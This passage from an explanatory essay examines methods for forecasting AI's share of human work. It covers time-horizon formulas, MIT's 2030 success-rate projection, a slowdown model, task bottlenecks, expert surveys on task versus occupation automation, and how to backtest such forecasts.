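where *h* is the model's time horizon and *F*(*h*) is the share of all working hours that people spend on tasks no longer than *h*. The formula assumes that length is a good measure of difficulty, that a model can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, and that each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes. To project the share forwards, Tadepalli also assumes a particular mathematical shape for the spread of long tasks.

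To see how the formula works with a simpler distribution, suppose task lengths are log-normal (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and half of all working hours go to tasks of eight hours or less. About two-thirds of the hours then go to tasks of between 48 minutes and 80 hours if the standard deviation is a factor of ten, or between 4 and 16 hours if it is a factor of two.

| Time horizon | Automated share, factor of ten | Automated share, factor of two |
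|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 27% | 2% |
| 4 hours | 38% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 62% | 84% |
| 32 hours | 73% | 98% |

The same steady progress looks more sudden in a workplace where tasks are similar in length than in one where they vary widely. Doubling the horizon from 8 to 16 hours adds 34 percentage points to the share in the first workplace and 12 in the second. If horizons double every 131 days, the share climbs from 16% to 84% in about nine months in the first and almost two and a half years in the second.

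Real collections of tasks seem to fall between these cases. The middle half of the tasks in OpenAI's GDPval take between two and eight hours, which would fit a log-normal distribution with a geometric standard deviation of about 2.8.

Weighting by hours makes a large difference. Of the 96 METR tasks that Tadepalli used, 84% take four hours or less, but they account for only 26% of the total hours. An eight-hour horizon would cover 63%.

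The assumption of a sharp cutoff is the weakest part of the formula, because real models fail at some tasks shorter than their horizon and succeed at some longer ones. If success falls with METR's slope of 0.6 per doubling, moving from an 8-hour to a 16-hour horizon raises the expected share of work done successfully from 50% to about 59% for the wide spread and 63% for the narrow one. The spread of task lengths therefore makes progress look sudden only if success also falls sharply as tasks get longer. If success fell as slowly as it does on MIT's curve, doubling the horizon would add only about two percentage points.

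The forecast also depends on the required reliability. A company that needs 80% success would have to use a horizon about five times shorter. In the example, this would reduce the horizon from 8 hours to 1.6 hours, and the automated share from 50% to 24% with the wide spread and to 1% with the narrow one.

Tadepalli uses a Pareto distribution for tasks longer than four hours. Under this distribution, every doubling of the horizon automates the same fraction of the remaining work, 1 − 2^(−*k*), where a higher *k* means fewer very long tasks. The main estimate of *k* is 1.31, which gives 60% per doubling, but it comes from only 15 tasks. Fitting the curve to METR tasks longer than one hour gives 30% per doubling, and using real jobs from open-source programmers gives 73%. After three doublings, people would still do 7% of the original work at the 60% rate, 34% at the 30% rate, and 2% at the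 73% rate.

The horizon trend could change too. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. If computing power stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 285.

A developer could avoid some of these assumptions by measuring the automated share directly. Tadepalli describes an attempt by Anthropic, which divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't use the individual ratings in their own forecasts.

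### MIT's projection for 2030

Mertens and colleagues project success rates directly instead of converting a horizon into a share of work. From workers' ratings of AI output, they forecast that by 2030 leading models will produce work of minimally sufficient quality on 88% to 97% of text-based tasks, depending on the task's length. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average worker's and 78% to 91% for work better than that.

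In spring 2024, the fitted success rates ranged from 44% on the longest tasks in the survey to 67% on the shortest. A gain of 0.41 in log-odds per year adds about 2.5 over six years, which raises those rates to about 90% and 96%.

Because all kinds of work share this curve, it also predicts that the differences between them will shrink. In the survey, the success rate was 50% for legal tasks and 69% for the text-based parts of installation and repair. The same gain of 2.5 in log-odds would raise these to about 92% and 96%. If legal work improved at only half the usual rate, it would reach about 77%.

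The projection assumes that the log-odds of success keep rising as fast as they did among models released up to August 2025, and that task length keeps affecting success by the same amount. Mertens and colleagues call the result an upper bound because limits on computing power, hardware and new algorithms could slow progress. But progress could also speed up, so the bound isn't strict.

The forecast also depends on the part of the curve with the least evidence. Most of the observed success rates are near the middle, where many different curves look alike, but the forecast is for the top. A second curve, the complementary log-log, which approaches 100% in a different way, gave similar results.

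Both curves eventually reach 100%, but real scores might not. Suppose workers wrongly reject one good answer in ten, so even a perfect model scores 90%. A curve with that ceiling could match the fitted success rates for a typical task in both spring 2024 and summer 2025, but after six years it would reach only about 88%, compared with 94% for the ordinary curve. The forecast failure rate would double, even though the two curves would fit the existing data almost equally well.

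Even a success rate of 97% would apply only to tasks that Mertens and colleagues judged suitable for a language model, with all the necessary information supplied. They point out that many jobs also involve physical work and dealing with people, so employers may reorganise jobs instead of eliminating them.

### A forecast that progress will slow

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming slowdown about as well as continued exponential growth. They divide progress by its source instead of by task, into improvements in base models and improvements in reasoning:

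time horizon = *c* × base × (1 + *d* × reasoning)

Here *c* and *d* are constants estimated from the data. The base and reasoning components each follow an S-shaped curve over time. Because the model multiplies them, growth in reasoning can keep their product growing as the base component levels off, and the product can look exponential for years. Once both have levelled off, the horizon stops growing unless researchers find another source of improvement on the same scale.

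In the fit, base models passed the midpoint of their curve in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its midpoint in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattens.

The fit is weak evidence. Ge and colleagues used only 15 models, the latest from November 2025, and tested their formula on the same data they used to fit it. The formula's average squared error was 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve, but the formula has more adjustable parameters. The comparison also puts METR's curve at a disadvantage because it measures errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its curve to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say they want to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast.

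They also fitted a single S-curve, with a much smaller error of 27, but later models have exceeded its ceiling. The curve's midpoint was June 2025, and an S-curve's ceiling is twice its height at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 138 minutes, so the ceiling was probably below five hours, or roughly seven on METR's newer set of tasks. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was well past that, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

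The two-part forecast is harder to test because METR's tasks are too short to measure the newest models reliably. But the best score on Epoch's general index rose from 162.5 in June 2026 to 166 with GPT-6 Astra in September, close to its usual pace of 14 points a year. That is evidence against an immediate plateau, though three months is a short period. Supporters could also say that a new breakthrough had kept progress going, so the forecast is testable only if they specify in advance what would count as a breakthrough.

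### Bottlenecks

An average is misleading when a job needs every task done. Suppose that an invoice in the accounts department counts as finished only if AI reads it, matches it and settles a dispute about it, and that success at each step is independent of success at the others.

| | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, weighted by hours | 69% | 88% | 94% |
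| Chance of completing all three tasks | 5% | 23% | 49% |
| Chance of settling the dispute | 12% | 27% | 50% |

After four years, the chance of finishing the whole job is almost the same as the chance of settling the dispute, so further progress on reading invoices would barely matter. The error from using a shared curve is also much larger for the whole job than for the average. Assuming a gain of 1 for disputes would have raised the two-year forecast for the whole job from 23% to 43%.

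If people can take over the tasks that AI fails at, a bottleneck limits how fast the work gets done but doesn't prevent it. For example, if AI did all the reading and matching instantly, people could spend all their time on disputes. Disputes now take up a tenth of their hours, so the same staff could handle at most ten times as many invoices.

Tadepalli gives a general version of this limit. If AI does a share *α* of the work and has unlimited capacity, output can grow by at most a factor of

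(1 − *α*)^(−1 / (1 − *σ*))

where *σ* measures how easily extra work on some tasks can make up for a shortage of work on others. When *σ* is 0, nothing can make up for a missing task, and automating 90% of the work allows at most a tenfold increase. At Tadepalli's main value of 0.61, the limit is about 370-fold. Nobody has measured *σ* for AI research, and Tadepalli took this value from a model of AI's effect on the economy. A forecast of how much faster research will go could therefore be wrong by a large factor even if it gets the automated share exactly right.

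Researchers have also tried to identify the bottlenecks in advance. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2017 study in which Frey and Osborne asked AI experts whether whole occupations could be automated. Frey and Osborne named three kinds of bottleneck: perceiving and handling objects, creative intelligence and social intelligence. According to the review, it is unclear how accurate their classification of occupations was. A list of tasks makes a proposed bottleneck easier to check, because researchers can test it separately as new models come out.

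### What experts say about tasks and occupations

In expert surveys, forecasts can depend heavily on whether the question is about tasks or jobs. In 2023, the research organisation AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about individual tasks as well as AI in general (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Their combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and at least a 50% chance that it could write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician by the same year.

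Researchers gave much later dates when the question covered everything people do. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives results from the latest edition of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table shows when researchers expected a 50% chance of each outcome.

| Machines can do, better and more cheaply than people | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
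|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2047 | 2042 |
| Every occupation | 2116 | 2098 |
| **Gap** | **69 years** | **56 years** |

It makes sense that AI would learn to do "every task" later than most single tasks. If AI had an independent 50% chance of learning to do each of ten tasks by 2028, the chance of it learning all ten by then would be about one in a thousand.

The gap between the forecasts for every task and every occupation is much harder to justify. An occupation is made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task by 2042, they should be able to do every occupation by then too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that the occupation question also requires businesses to put the technology to use. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* told researchers to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both questions. According to Portfolio,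 AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definitions and wording may contribute. Thinking about a whole job may also remind people of obstacles they overlook when thinking about tasks.

Even when the definition stays the same, smaller changes in wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the task and occupation answers in a reanalysis and recommends reporting a range, from a 20% chance of full automation becoming feasible by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. This range is less misleading than a single median, but it mixes real uncertainty about AI with an unexplained inconsistency in the answers.

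The latest survey has other limits. About 10% of the researchers invited responded, and 1,580 responses remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. The answers also predate nearly all the models that current forecasts must account for.

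A definition of artificial general intelligence can allow for some unfinished tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines it as a system that beats a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming most of the panel will agree this century that such a system exists, the median expert expected them to do so by 2050. A system could meet this definition and still fail at the slowest tenth of the tasks in every job, which might include all the bottlenecks.

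### Checking a forecast

An analyst can test a forecasting method before relying on it by hiding some of the data and predicting it from the rest. If the hidden data comes from later models, this tests whether the trend holds over time. The analyst can also hide some of the tasks, to see whether the method applies to work that hasn't been measured.

| | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
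| **Tasks used to fit the curve** | Used for fitting | Test whether the trend continues |
| **Hidden tasks** | Test whether the curve applies to other tasks | Test both at once |

For example, an analyst could fit the curves to models released before 2025, then predict the scores of models from 2025. The analyst would predict scores on the hidden tasks using only what a forecaster would know in advance, such as the tasks' length or the abilities they require. As when testing a taxonomy, it is best to hide whole groups of similar tasks.

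The method should beat simpler ones, such as assuming no change or the same yearly gain for every task. Roughly 80% of results should also fall inside its 80% ranges. Testing one later model on a thousand tasks is still close to a single test of the trend, because an unexpectedly good model can raise all the scores together. The analyst should therefore repeat the exercise with several cutoff dates.

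MIT's projection would be fairly easy to test this way. Its equation gives leading models a success rate of about 71% on 90-minute tasks in August 2025 and 79% a year later. If workers rated 1,000 answers to tasks of that length from a leading August 2026 model, the margin of error would be about three points, small enough to distinguish continued progress from a plateau.

Forecasts for named benchmarks have a short track record. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts for five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate. The forecasters expected faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' survey did, and half of the forecasters predicted that machines would outperform people at every task by 2030.

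Other groups have been too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that benchmark results outpaced most of the panel's near-term expectations. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress and finds that superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own figures for a continuation of the trend were also too low.

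This record covers only a year or two and mostly concerns benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for whole occupations. Researchers will be able to score the predictions about payment websites and pop songs by 2028, but may have to wait until the end of the century for the ones about every occupation.
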